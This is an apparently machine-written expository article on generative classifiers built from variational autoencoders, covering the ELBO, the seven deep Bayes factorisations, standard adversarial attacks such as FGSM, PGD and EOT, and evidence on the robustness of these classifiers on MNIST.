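# Generative classifiers built from variational autoencoders, and their resistance to white-box adversarial attacks

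## Generative classification, variational autoencoders and white-box attacks

A generative classifier labels an input by comparing how probable that input is under a statistical model of each class. Ordinary neural classifiers instead map an image directly to label probabilities, without modeling what images look like. They are accurate, but someone can often change the predicted label to nearly any other by shifting the image's pixels by amounts almost too small to see. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples.

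At about the same time, two groups tested whether generative classifiers resist adversarial attacks better than ordinary networks do. Both built their classifiers from variational autoencoders, neural models that learn to generate data resembling their training set. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, trained a separate autoencoder for each handwritten digit. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, proposed a family of models they named deep Bayes. Both groups reported that their classifiers were more resistant, at a time when stronger attacks had defeated nearly every earlier defence.

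### Classifying with Bayes' rule

Write $x$ for the input, here a list of pixel values, and $y$ for the label. A discriminative classifier models only $p(y|x)$, the probability of the label given the input. A generative classifier models inputs and labels jointly, usually as $p(x,y) = p(x|y)\,p(y)$, and obtains the label probabilities from Bayes' rule:

$$p(y|x) = \frac{p(x|y)\,p(y)}{\sum_c p(x|y_c)\,p(y_c)}.$$

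The factor $p(y)$ is the frequency of the class, which one can count in the training data. The factor $p(x|y)$ is harder to estimate because it is a probability density over every possible image of that class. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, illustrate the rule with two models of earthquakes, one for type A and one for type B. The model that better describes the recorded data indicates the more probable type.

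In practice, the classifier computes a score $\log p(x,y_c)$ for each class, and a softmax (exponentiate every score, then divide each result by their total) turns the scores into probabilities. Ordinary networks also end in a softmax, applied to numbers called logits. The generative classifier's scores take the place of these logits, so many attacks written for ordinary networks run on it unchanged. Li and colleagues stress that, unlike a logit, each score has a definite meaning, the log-probability of this image occurring together with this label.

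The softmax discards part of that meaning. If two classes score −100 and −103 on an image, the first class gets a probability of about 95%. It gets the same probability on a second image where the scores are −1000 and −1003, although the model rates that image as less probable than the first by a factor of $e^{900}$. The final probabilities therefore omit the information, present in the scores, that neither class explains the second image.

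The simplest generative classifier is naive Bayes, which treats the components of the input as independent once the class is known:

$$p(x|y) = \prod_{d=1}^{D} p(x_d|y).$$

For black-and-white images, training naive Bayes means counting how often each pixel is white in each class. The method works tolerably on some kinds of data but badly on images, because pixels are far from independent. Suppose half of all writers put a crossbar on the digit 7, and the bar covers eight pixels. Naive Bayes learns that each of those pixels is white half the time. It therefore assigns a probability of 1 in 256 to the complete bar, 1 in 256 to no bar, and the remaining 99% to scattered pieces of a bar that nobody writes.

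Even apart from this defect, generative classifiers tend to be less accurate than discriminative ones when data is plentiful. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, compared naive Bayes with logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart. They proved that with unlimited data, logistic regression has an error at least as low as that of naive Bayes. However, naive Bayes can approach its own limiting error with far fewer examples. Under certain conditions, the number it needs grows logarithmically with the number of input features, while the number logistic regression needs grows linearly. Their experiments on fifteen datasets broadly followed the theory. Kingma and Welling explain that generative models make stronger assumptions about the data, and these are nearly always somewhat wrong, so with plenty of data a classifier without them will usually make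 fewer errors. A generative classifier for images therefore needs another benefit to justify the lost accuracy, and the proposed benefit here is robustness.

### The variational autoencoder

A better model of images has to let pixels vary together. Latent variable models do this by adding an unobserved vector $z$, from which the model generates the picture. For handwritten digits one can imagine its coordinates as slant, stroke width, or the presence of a crossbar, though training attaches no such names to them. The model first draws $z$ from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, the prior, and then draws the image from $p(x|z)$. The probability of an image is the total over all the values of $z$ that might have produced it:

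$$p(x) = \int p(x|z)\,p(z)\,dz.$$

Pixels may still be independent given $z$, but integrating over $z$ makes them dependent. In the example of the 7, a latent coordinate that switches the whole crossbar on or off is enough to capture the dependence between the crossbar's pixels.

The variational autoencoder, or VAE, is a way of training such a model when neural networks define its distributions. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, took as prior a standard Gaussian, $p(z) = \mathcal{N}(0, I)$, with mean zero and unit variance in every direction. A network called the decoder maps $z$ to the parameters of $p(x|z)$. For binary pixels these are probabilities of being white. For grey levels the usual choice is a Gaussian centred on the decoder's output image $G(z)$, which gives

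$$\log p(x|z) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\lVert x - G(z)\rVert_2^2 + \text{constant},$$

so that a good explanation of $x$ is a $z$ whose decoded image lies close to $x$, pixel by pixel.

The integral for $p(x)$ has no exact solution because it contains a neural network. Estimating it by drawing $z$ from the prior would take far too many samples, since almost every draw decodes to an image unlike $x$. The VAE therefore adds a second network, the encoder, which takes $x$ and outputs a distribution $q(z|x)$ over the values of $z$ likely to have produced it. This is normally a Gaussian with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each latent coordinate (a different $\sigma$ from the decoder's fixed width above).

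The training objective follows in a few lines, which Schott and colleagues set out in an appendix. Multiply and divide by $q(z|x)$ inside the integral, and read the result as an average over draws from the encoder:

$$\log p(x) = \log \int q(z|x)\,\frac{p(x|z)\,p(z)}{q(z|x)}\,dz = \log \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\!\left[\frac{p(x|z)\,p(z)}{q(z|x)}\right].$$

The logarithm is a concave function, so by Jensen's inequality the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

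$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\!\left[\log \frac{p(x|z)\,p(z)}{q(z|x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Its first term measures reconstruction, or how probable the original image is under the decoder, given the image's code. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, and it penalises codes that differ from the prior. With Gaussians it has a closed form, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2)$. A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing to this penalty and carries no information about the image. Moving its mean to 2 adds two units of log-probability to the penalty, and the reconstruction term must rise by at least as much to make up for it.

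Kingma and Welling show that the gap between $\log p(x)$ and the ELBO equals the KL divergence between $q(z|x)$ and the true distribution of $z$ given $x$. Training both networks together to raise the ELBO improves the generative model and tightens the bound. The gap matters more for classification than for image generation, because a poor encoder can understate one class's score more than another's and so change the ranking of the classes.

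Gradient-based training also requires differentiating through the random draw of $z$. The reparameterisation trick makes this possible by drawing noise $\epsilon$ from a standard Gaussian and setting $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$. For a fixed $\epsilon$, $z$ is then a smooth function of the encoder's outputs, $\mu$ and $\sigma$. An attacker can use the same trick to differentiate a class score with respect to the pixels.

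The VAE takes its name from the ordinary autoencoder, a network that compresses its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. The ordinary autoencoder assigns each input a single code, and nothing prevents the codes from forming isolated clusters. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, points out that decoding a point from the empty space between clusters yields meaningless output. The VAE's injected noise and KL term counter this by making the latent space more homogeneous. *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017), a review, notes that removing both turns the VAE into a classical autoencoder.

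A VAE must incorporate the label $y$ to classify images. Schott and colleagues fit a separate VAE to the images of each class, and each VAE gives a bound on $\log p(x|y)$ for its class. Li and colleagues instead use a single model of $x$, $z$ and $y$, arranged in one of seven ways, and give the encoder both the image and a candidate label.

### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, define an adversarial example for an input $x$ with true label $y$ as an altered input $x'$ that lies close to $x$ and that the classifier gets wrong. In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do, while in a targeted attack the attacker picks the label in advance. "Close" needs a measure of distance, and the literature mostly uses three norms of the difference $\delta = x' - x$:

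- $L_0$ counts the pixels that changed, however large each change is.
- $L_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value.

The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest distance by which the attacker may change an input. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 grey pixels with values from 0 to 1, Schott and colleagues reported accuracy at budgets of 12 in $L_0$, 1.5 in $L_2$ and 0.3 in $L_\infty$. These budgets allow very different changes, so robustness in one norm implies little about robustness in another. An attacker who changes all 784 pixels by 0.3 stays within the $L_\infty$ budget but moves the image an $L_2$ distance of 8.4, more than five times the $L_2$ budget. An attacker who flips twelve pixels from black to white stays within the $L_0$ budget but exceeds the other two.

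A change of 0.3 would be large on a photograph, but MNIST pixels are almost all pure black or pure white, so a digit stays legible after the shift, and rounding each pixel back to black or white removes most of the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, the customary $L_\infty$ budget is 8/255. This lets the attacker change each colour value, stored as a whole number from 0 to 255, by up to eight steps, which is about 0.03 on the unit scale and roughly a tenth of the MNIST budget.

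A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and any other relevant detail of the classifier, and so can compute the gradient of its output with respect to every pixel. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. White-box access is the harsher test, and a defence that withstands it does not depend on keeping the classifier's details secret.

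### The standard attacks

The common white-box attacks all start from a loss $L(x,y)$ that is large when the classifier does badly on the true label, typically the cross-entropy $-\log p(y|x)$, and push the pixels in the direction that increases it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced, takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

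The method moves every pixel by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The paper attributes the method's success to the near-linearity of neural networks. If a score is a weighted sum of pixels, moving each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction changes the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Over thousands of pixels, these small changes add up to a large one. One network in that study misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

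*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger, iterative version. It starts from a random point within the budget and takes many small gradient steps, projecting the image back inside the budget after each one, which for $L_\infty$ means clipping each pixel. The momentum iterative method (MIM) accumulates gradients from earlier steps and moves along the sign of the running total, so a single misleading gradient diverts the search less.

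The Carlini–Wagner attack, usually in $L_2$, drops the fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that works. In the notation of Tramèr and colleagues it maximises

$$L(x',y) - \lambda\,\lVert x' - x\rVert,$$

and searches over the weight $\lambda$ for the setting that gives the least distorted success. Its results come as distances, whereas those of PGD come as accuracies at a stated budget.

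All of these attacks can overestimate robustness but not underestimate it. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists at a certain distance, but an attack can also fail to find one that exists. Measured robustness is therefore always an upper bound on true robustness, and a better attack can only lower that bound.

### When gradients mislead

The gap between measured and real robustness is widest under gradient masking, a defect that makes a model's gradients uninformative without removing its adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues describe a defence that masks gradients on purpose. The network keeps only the $k$ largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change in the input changes which units are active and makes the output jump. The gradient at one point then carries almost no information about the function a short distance away, so PGD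 does not move steadily towards an adversarial example.

Masking can also arise by accident. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, reports a finding that networks trained against FGSM resisted white-box attacks better than black-box ones. This is suspicious, since an attacker with more knowledge should never do worse. The usual check, which Li and colleagues applied to their own models, is to run attacks that never differentiate the defended classifier, for instance by crafting examples on a substitute network or estimating gradients numerically from the classifier's outputs. If these attacks succeed where PGD fails, PGD failed because the classifier's gradients were unreliable.

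Randomness causes a related difficulty. A VAE-based classifier may draw fresh values of $z$ each time it scores an image, so the gradient an attacker computes belongs to one set of draws and the prediction to another. The remedy is to average over the randomness. Write $F(x;\rho)$ for the output of a classifier that depends on internal random draws $\rho$. The attacker repeats the draw $K$ times, independently, and computes

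$$\bar{g}(x) = \frac{\nabla_x F(x;\rho_1) + \dots + \nabla_x F(x;\rho_K)}{K},$$

which estimates the gradient of the classifier's average output, and then feeds $\bar{g}$ into PGD or any other attack. This technique goes by the name of expectation over transformation, or EOT. An evaluation of a sampling classifier that omits it may mistake noise for robustness.

### Adversarial training, the defence to beat

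The most successful defence for discriminative networks leaves the network's form alone and changes its training data. In adversarial training, each step first attacks the current network and then updates the weights on the attacked images with their correct labels. In the version due to Madry and colleagues the attack is PGD, and the training problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big],$$

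where $\theta$ stands for the weights. When Schott and colleagues wrote in 2018, this was the only defence that researchers generally regarded as effective, and on MNIST the strongest attack at $\epsilon = 0.3$ in $L_\infty$ still left it with 88.79% accuracy.

The weakness of adversarial training is that someone has to choose the norm and the perturbation budget beforehand. Schott and colleagues found the MNIST network of Madry and colleagues highly vulnerable to $L_2$ and $L_0$ perturbations, and argued that it had overfitted to the norm used in training. A generative classifier avoids this choice because its training includes no attacks, so any robustness must come from its model of the data.

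### The off-manifold conjecture

The reason to expect generative classifiers to be robust is geometrical. Almost every arrangement of 784 grey pixels is noise. The arrangements that look like a 7 vary in only a few ways, so they occupy something like a thin curved surface, called a manifold, inside the space of all images. According to the "off-manifold" conjecture, adversarial examples lie far from the manifold of real data. On this view, the attacker's perturbation pushes the image into a region with no training examples, where a discriminative network's output is more or less arbitrary.

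If the conjecture holds, a classifier that models each class's data has the information required to resist attacks. Li and colleagues consider an image of a cat that a classifier has wrongly labelled "dog". They argue that either the image is ambiguous or a perfect generative model would give it an unusually low joint probability with the label "dog". To make a generative classifier choose the wrong class, the attacker has to bring the image closer to what the model of dogs can produce than to what the model of cats can produce, which should require a visible change. The raw scores also show when an image fits every class badly, which the softmax can hide, so a rule can use them to reject such inputs.

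Several earlier defences used generative models to clean up an image before passing it to an ordinary network. Schott and colleagues argue that these defences failed because many adversarial examples look like normal data, and because the network that classifies the cleaned image is as vulnerable as before. Classifying by likelihood removes the need for this second network.

This remains a conjecture. Li and colleagues presented it as one and noted that Gilmer and colleagues had challenged it with a synthetic task of classifying points on spheres. Even if it is true, it applies to a perfect model of the data, while a trained VAE is an approximation whose density may be wrong exactly where an attacker would look. The classifier also estimates that density indirectly, using an encoder to find the values of $z$ that explain the image. Schott and colleagues point out that the encoder is itself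 a neural network open to adversarial perturbation.

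## Seven ways to connect input, label and latent variable

A classifier built from a VAE needs a joint model of the image $x$, the label $y$ and the latent vector $z$, and its designer has to decide how these variables depend on one another. To test the effect of this choice, Li and colleagues wrote down seven factorisations of $p(x,z,y)$, trained a classifier from each, and attacked all seven classifiers.

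### The seven models

All seven models use the same architecture for the encoder $q(z|x,y)$, and the table lists the other networks that each one needs. The symbol $p_D$ marks a distribution that comes from the data and needs no network, such as the class frequencies $p_D(y)$. The prior $p(z)$ also needs no network.

| Model | $p(x,z,y)$ | Networks besides the encoder | How the data arise |
|---|---|---|---|
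| GFZ | $p(z)\,p(y\mid z)\,p(x\mid z,y)$ | $p(y\mid z)$, $p(x\mid z,y)$ | Draw a latent vector, draw a label that suits it, then draw the image from both |
| GFY | $p_D(y)\,p(z\mid y)\,p(x\mid z,y)$ | $p(z\mid y)$, $p(x\mid z,y)$ | Pick a label, draw a latent vector typical of it, then draw the image from both |
| GBZ | $p(z)\,p(y\mid z)\,p(x\mid z)$ | $p(y\mid z)$, $p(x\mid z)$ | Draw a latent vector, then draw the label and the image from it separately |
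| GBY | $p_D(y)\,p(z\mid y)\,p(x\mid z)$ | $p(z\mid y)$, $p(x\mid z)$ | Pick a label, draw a latent vector typical of it, then draw the image from the latent vector alone |
| DFX | $p_D(x)\,p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid z,x)$ | $p(z\mid x)$, $p(y\mid z,x)$ | Take an image, draw a latent vector from it, then draw the label from both |
| DFZ | $p(z)\,p(x\mid z)\,p(y\mid z,x)$ | $p(x\mid z)$, $p(y\mid z,x)$ | Draw a latent vector, draw an image from it, then draw the label from both |
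| DBX | $p_D(x)\,p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid z)$ | $p(z\mid x)$, $p(y\mid z)$ | Take an image, draw a latent vector from it, then draw the label from the latent vector alone |

The first letter of each model's name is G for generative or D for discriminative. A D model has at least one factor conditioned on the image, and a G model has none. The second letter is F for fully connected, meaning that every pair of variables has a direct link, or B for bottleneck, meaning that the image and the label have no direct link. The last letter is the variable that comes first in the factorization.

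The input, label and latent variable $z$ can be ordered in six ways. Li and colleagues leave out the two orders that put $z$ last, because a latent variable that nothing else depends on has no effect on classification. The other four orders give GFZ, GFY, DFX and DFZ. Deleting the direct link between input and label turns GFZ into GBZ, GFY into GBY and DFX into DBX. It also turns DFZ into GBZ, so there are three bottleneck models, which brings the total to seven.

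### What happens to p(x)

DFX and DBX do not estimate how probable an image is, so they cannot notice that an input is odd. In DFX the joint probability of an image and class $c$ is

$$p(x,y_c) = p_D(x)\int p(z|x)\,p(y_c|z,x)\,dz = p_D(x)\,A_c(x).$$

Here $A_c(x)$ is an average of label probabilities, so the values of $A_c(x)$ over all classes add up to 1. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(y_c|x) = \frac{p_D(x)\,A_c(x)}{\sum_k p_D(x)\,A_k(x)} = A_c(x),$$

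and $p_D(x)$ is gone. The same algebra holds for DBX, with $p(y_c|z)$ in place of $p(y_c|z,x)$. Training never estimates $p_D(x)$ either, because $\log p_D(x)$ contains no weights and only adds a constant to the objective. If someone submits a picture of a shoe to a DBX digit classifier, the classifier returns probabilities for the ten digits as usual, and it holds no number that would mark the shoe as unlike the training data.

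DFZ contains a model of the image. Its joint probability is $\int p(z)\,p(x|z)\,p(y_c|z,x)\,dz$, and summing this over the classes gives $p(x) = \int p(z)\,p(x|z)\,dz$, which one can estimate with the decoder. The softmax divides $p(x)$ out of the label probabilities, but a rejection test can still use it. Li and colleagues therefore describe DFZ as intermediate between generative and discriminative models.

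DFZ differs from the G models mainly in its network $p(y|z,x)$, which takes the pixels directly. Dividing by $p(x)$ does not by itself explain why DFZ should classify differently, because Bayes' rule does the same in the G models. If training leads the network to ignore $z$ and compute some function $f(y|x)$, the integral reduces to $f(y|x)$. DFZ then labels images exactly as an ordinary neural classifier does, and its image model has no influence on the label. The factorisation does not prevent this. GBZ is DFZ without the direct path from pixels to label. Under attack, DFZ did about as badly as DFX.

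### What a bottleneck implies

In a bottleneck model, all the information in the image about the label has to pass through $z$. The term refers to how the variables are connected, not the size of $z$, so a model with a very long latent vector can still have a bottleneck. Li and colleagues included these models because the structure forces the classifier to use the latent code.

The three bottleneck factorisations look like different accounts of where images come from, but they make the same assumption. This takes two lines to derive from the table. The product rule lets one write the joint probability of two variables in either order, so in GBY $p(y)\,p(z|y) = p(z)\,p(y|z)$, and in DBX $p(x)\,p(z|x) = p(z)\,p(x|z)$. Substituting these gives, for all three models,

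$$p(x,z,y) = p(z)\,p(y|z)\,p(x|z).$$

Dividing by $p(z)$ shows that $p(x,y|z) = p(x|z)\,p(y|z)$. The image and the label are independent once $z$ is known, and each model therefore predicts by

$$p(y|x) = \int p(y|z)\,p(z|x)\,dz.$$

As an example of the equivalence, suppose $z$ takes two values, $a$ and $b$, equally often. One patch of the image is dark with probability 0.8 under $a$ and 0.2 under $b$, and the label is 7 with probability 0.9 under $a$ and 0.1 under $b$. If the patch is dark, GBZ gives the label 7 a probability of $(0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.1)/0.5 = 0.74$. Converting the same numbers to the form of GBY gives $p(a|7) = 0.9$, and converting them to the form of DBX gives $p(a|\text{dark}) = 0.8$. Both forms also give the label 7 a probability of 0.74.

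The four fully connected models, GFZ, GFY, DFX and DFZ, assume no independence between the variables. Each applies the product rule to the three variables in a different order, and the product rule holds for every joint distribution. The four models can therefore express the same distributions, provided that their networks are flexible enough.

Even the bottleneck assumption constrains the classifier only when $z$ and the networks are also limited. Without those limits, one coordinate of $z$ can encode the label, so $p(x|z)$ can depend on the label through that coordinate and the model can match any distribution of images and labels.

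Differences in robustness within the bottleneck group, or within the fully connected group, must therefore come from how the networks parameterise the distributions, from training, and from approximate inference, rather than from the factorisation itself. Two models that represent the same joint distribution and compute with it exactly assign the same label to every image, so they have the same adversarial examples.

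Li and colleagues make every distribution over $z$ a Gaussian with independent coordinates, except those implied by Bayes' rule. Among the bottleneck models, GBY has one such Gaussian per class, so its $\log p(y|z)$ is a quadratic function of $z$, up to a term shared by all classes. GBZ computes $p(y|z)$ with a neural network that has a hidden layer of 500 units and can represent much more complicated class boundaries. In DBX, a convolutional network maps the image directly to a Gaussian over $z$, whereas in GBZ and GBY, $p(z|x)$ follows from the decoder and gives more weight to values of $z$ that reproduce the image.

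The training objectives differ as well. Writing out the ELBO for each model gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{GBZ:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x|z) + \log p(y|z)] - D_{KL}\big(q(z|x,y)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\\
\text{GBY:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x|z)] - D_{KL}\big(q(z|x,y)\,\|\,p(z|y)\big) + \log p_D(y)\\
\text{DBX:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(y|z)] - D_{KL}\big(q(z|x,y)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big) + \log p_D(x).
\end{aligned}$$

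GBZ has to reconstruct both the image and the label. GBY has to reconstruct the image, and labels affect its training only through the class-dependent distribution of $z$. DBX only has to predict the label. *Learning Consistent Deep Generative Models from Sparse Data via Prediction Constraints* (2020) warns that when images and labels are fitted jointly, a flexible but wrong generative model can harm the predictions. Each classifier also estimates its integral over $z$ from ten samples drawn from the encoder, and the error of that estimate may differ between classifiers.

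Li and colleagues do not give this derivation, and they conclude, contrary to it, that the structure of the graphical model has a significant impact on robustness. The seven classifiers did behave differently in their experiments, but each factorisation had its own networks and objective, so the experiments do not show that the structure alone caused the differences. Delavande and Megdoud, who reran a small part of the work for a student report, note that $z$ is the only link between $x$ and $y$ in GBZ because $x$ and $y$ are conditionally independent given $z$, but they do not extend the point to GBY and DBX. Tramèr and colleagues, who later attacked GBZ, remark that an implementation's behaviour is often a better guide than the theory behind it.

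*Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) relies more on the graph. It argues that a causal graph lets a network learn causal relations instead of mere correlations, and that this improves robustness. Its graph adds a variable for the adversarial perturbation, so it can represent things that the seven models cannot. The derivation above rules out a benefit from the direction of the arrows, but not from this added variable. A trained classifier is a fixed function from images to labels, and reversing an arrow without changing the joint distribution does not change that function. This holds even though an attacker intervenes on the image and causal direction matters for predicting the effects of interventions.

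### Varying the size of the bottleneck

If the bottleneck protects a classifier by limiting what passes from image to label, a smaller $z$ should protect it more. Li and colleagues tested this on MNIST by training DBX, GBY and GBZ with 16, 32, 64 and 128 latent dimensions and attacking them with FGSM, PGD and MIM. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed with the number of dimensions, staying near 99% for DBX and GBY and between 96.6% and 97.5% for GBZ. The table below gives accuracy under MIM with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.2.

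| Model | 16 dimensions | 32 dimensions | 64 dimensions | 128 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBX | 37.1% | 27.6% | 28.7% | 1.3% |
| GBY | 34.6% | 25.8% | 22.9% | 23.7% |
| GBZ | 36.4% | 35.5% | 27.4% | 32.1% |

DBX clearly loses robustness as $z$ grows, and much of the loss comes in the last step, from 64 to 128 dimensions. Its accuracy declines more steadily under PGD at the same budget, from 36.6% through 26.8% and 18.3% to 3.0%. The trend is weaker for GBY, whose accuracy under PGD falls from 49.7% to 35.1%. GBZ has no clear trend. Its accuracy under PGD was 62.8% with 16 dimensions, 57.4% with 64 and 57.5% with 128, and the model with 64 dimensions did best under FGSM. Li and colleagues suspect that GBZ's optimisation sometimes settled in poor local optima. They report one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated training runs, so differences of a few points may be noise.

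The objectives may explain why the number of latent dimensions matters most for DBX. In GBZ the KL term measures the distance to a fixed prior, so it penalizes every coordinate that carries information about the image, and extra coordinates can remain unused. GBY has a similar penalty relative to the typical $z$ of each class. In DBX the KL term compares the encoder with $p(z|x)$, a trained network that also takes the image as input. The two can match exactly however much detail $z$ carries, so the number of dimensions is the main limit on that detail. This explanation fits the order of the three trends, but nobody has tested it directly.

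Maggipinto, Terzi and Susto (2020), in *β-Variational Classifiers Under Attack*, controlled the information in $z$ more directly. Their classifier has the same factorisation as GBZ, but its encoder takes only the image, and a modified KL term pulls the amount of information in $z$ towards a chosen target. They varied this target on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing, and found no particular relation between the target and accuracy under PGD.

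Their results also support the derivation. One version of their MNIST classifier, with an added sparsity penalty, fell from 94% accuracy on clean images to 13.6% at a budget of 0.075. Li and colleagues' GBZ model with 64 dimensions kept 85.1% accuracy at the larger budget of 0.1, under a PGD attack with the same number and size of steps. The two classifiers share a factorisation but differ in encoder, objective and architecture.

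### Earlier relatives

Most of these structures had appeared before in work with other aims. Kingma, Rezende and colleagues (2014), in *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models*, wanted to train classifiers when only a few images have labels. Their model M1 is an ordinary VAE trained without labels, followed by a separate classifier trained on draws of $z$. It has the links of GBZ, but the labels play no part in shaping $z$. Their model M2 has the factorisation

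$$p(x,z,y) = p(y)\,p(z)\,p(x|y,z),$$

which is GFY with the extra assumption that $z$ does not depend on the label. For digits this encourages $z$ to record the writing style while $y$ records which digit it is. The classifier of Schott and colleagues, with one VAE per class, also corresponds to GFY. Kingma and colleagues then stacked the two models by placing M2 on top of the latent vector of M1:

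$$p(x,y,z_1,z_2) = p(y)\,p(z_2)\,p(z_1|y,z_2)\,p(x|z_1).$$

Integrating out $z_2$ leaves GBY, with a more flexible distribution of $z_1$ for each class than a single Gaussian.

Unlike deep Bayes, M2 classifies new images with $q(y|x)$, the same network that guesses missing labels during training. The basic M2 objective trains this network only on unlabelled images, so Kingma and colleagues add an ordinary classification loss on the labelled ones. An attacker of M2 therefore faces a discriminative classifier, even though a generative model helped to train it.

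The closest relative of DBX is the variational information bottleneck, or VIB, which Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, derived from information theory. They look for a code $z$ that maximises $I(z;y) - \beta\, I(z;x)$, where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable reveals about another. The first term rewards a code that predicts the label, the second penalises one that retains details of the image, and $\beta$ sets the balance. Neither term is tractable for a neural network, so they minimise a bound on the negative of this objective:

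$$\mathbb{E}_{p(z|x)}[-\log q(y|z)] + \beta\, D_{KL}\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,r(z)\big),$$

with $r(z)$ a standard Gaussian. To classify, they draw $z$ from $p(z|x)$ and average $q(y|z)$ over the draws, which is the prediction rule of DBX. Unlike DBX, VIB charges for information by comparing the code with a fixed distribution. Alemi and colleagues also show that the VAE objective is a special case of an unsupervised version of theirs, with $\beta = 1$.

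On MNIST, VIB had an error of 1.13%, against 1.38% for a comparable deterministic network, and the best models passed roughly 10 to 100 bits per image through the bottleneck. Alemi and colleagues also reported better resistance to adversarial examples. Their intuition was that small, idiosyncratic perturbations don't easily pass through the bottleneck because each image maps to a distribution of codes. Li and colleagues found DBX similarly resistant to FGSM and saw this as consistent with the earlier result.

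Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, including Alemi, re-examined the claim in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021). VIB again looked robust to FGSM on MNIST, suspiciously so at a budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every image solid grey, which should reduce accuracy to about 10%, but it stayed higher. PGD at a budget of 0.2 reduced accuracy to zero with enough random restarts, which showed that misleading gradients had weakened the earlier attack. On CIFAR-10 they tested a variant whose reference distribution depends on the class. Under a stronger set of attacks, its accuracy varied widely with the random seed and reached 15.8% at best, while undefended networks scored zero.

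The same warning sign appears in the size experiment of Li and colleagues, where DBX with 16 dimensions still had 52.3% accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.5. PGD cut that to 1.8%, so the FGSM figures for DBX are weak evidence of its robustness. Li and colleagues mention no restarts for PGD, so the PGD figures may also be too high.

Korshunova and colleagues also built a toy problem in which the sign of one feature always gives the correct label and a second, more fragile feature agrees with the label 90% of the time. The ideal information bottleneck would keep the first feature and discard the second. The VIB classifier they trained used both, and shifting the fragile feature was enough to make it misclassify inputs.

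## From encoder and decoders to a class score

A deep Bayes classifier's factorisation determines which probabilities it multiplies together. To label an image, the classifier must also integrate their product over every possible $z$, once for each class. It can only estimate these integrals, and Li and colleagues use the same kind of estimate for all seven models. The steps are easiest to follow in GBZ on MNIST, the model that later attacks concentrated on.

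### Scoring one image with GBZ

GBZ consists of three networks. The encoder passes the image through three convolutional layers with 64 channels each, then two fully connected layers of 500 units. The first fully connected layer also receives the candidate label, encoded as ten numbers, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. The input decoder maps the 64 coordinates of $z$ to a 28 × 28 image, and the label decoder maps the same $z$ to probabilities for the ten digits.

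Suppose the image shows a 7. The classifier goes through all ten labels, and for each label $y_c$ it carries out the following steps, which Tramèr and colleagues set out from the released code:

1. The encoder takes the image $x$ and the label $y_c$ and outputs a mean and a spread for each latent coordinate.
2. The classifier draws $K$ latent vectors $z_c^1, \dots, z_c^K$ from that Gaussian. The default is $K = 10$.
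3. For each draw, the input decoder produces an image $G(z_c^k)$ and the label decoder produces label probabilities $p(y|z_c^k)$.
4. Four terms add up to a score for the draw:

$$s_c^k = -\lVert x - G(z_c^k)\rVert_2^2 + \log p(y_c|z_c^k) + \log p(z_c^k) - \log q(z_c^k|x,y_c).$$

5. The logarithm of the mean exponential of these scores is the class score:

$$\ell_c = \log\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_c^k}.$$

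Once every class has a score, the softmax turns the ten scores into probabilities, $p(y_c|x) \approx e^{\ell_c}/\sum_j e^{\ell_j}$, and the classifier picks the largest.

The first term is the negative reconstruction error, and the second is the negative cross-entropy between the label decoder's output and the candidate label. The third is the log prior, which is low when $z$ is far from the origin. The fourth subtracts the log of the encoder's density at $z$, so that values of $z$ sampled often from the encoder don't count too much.

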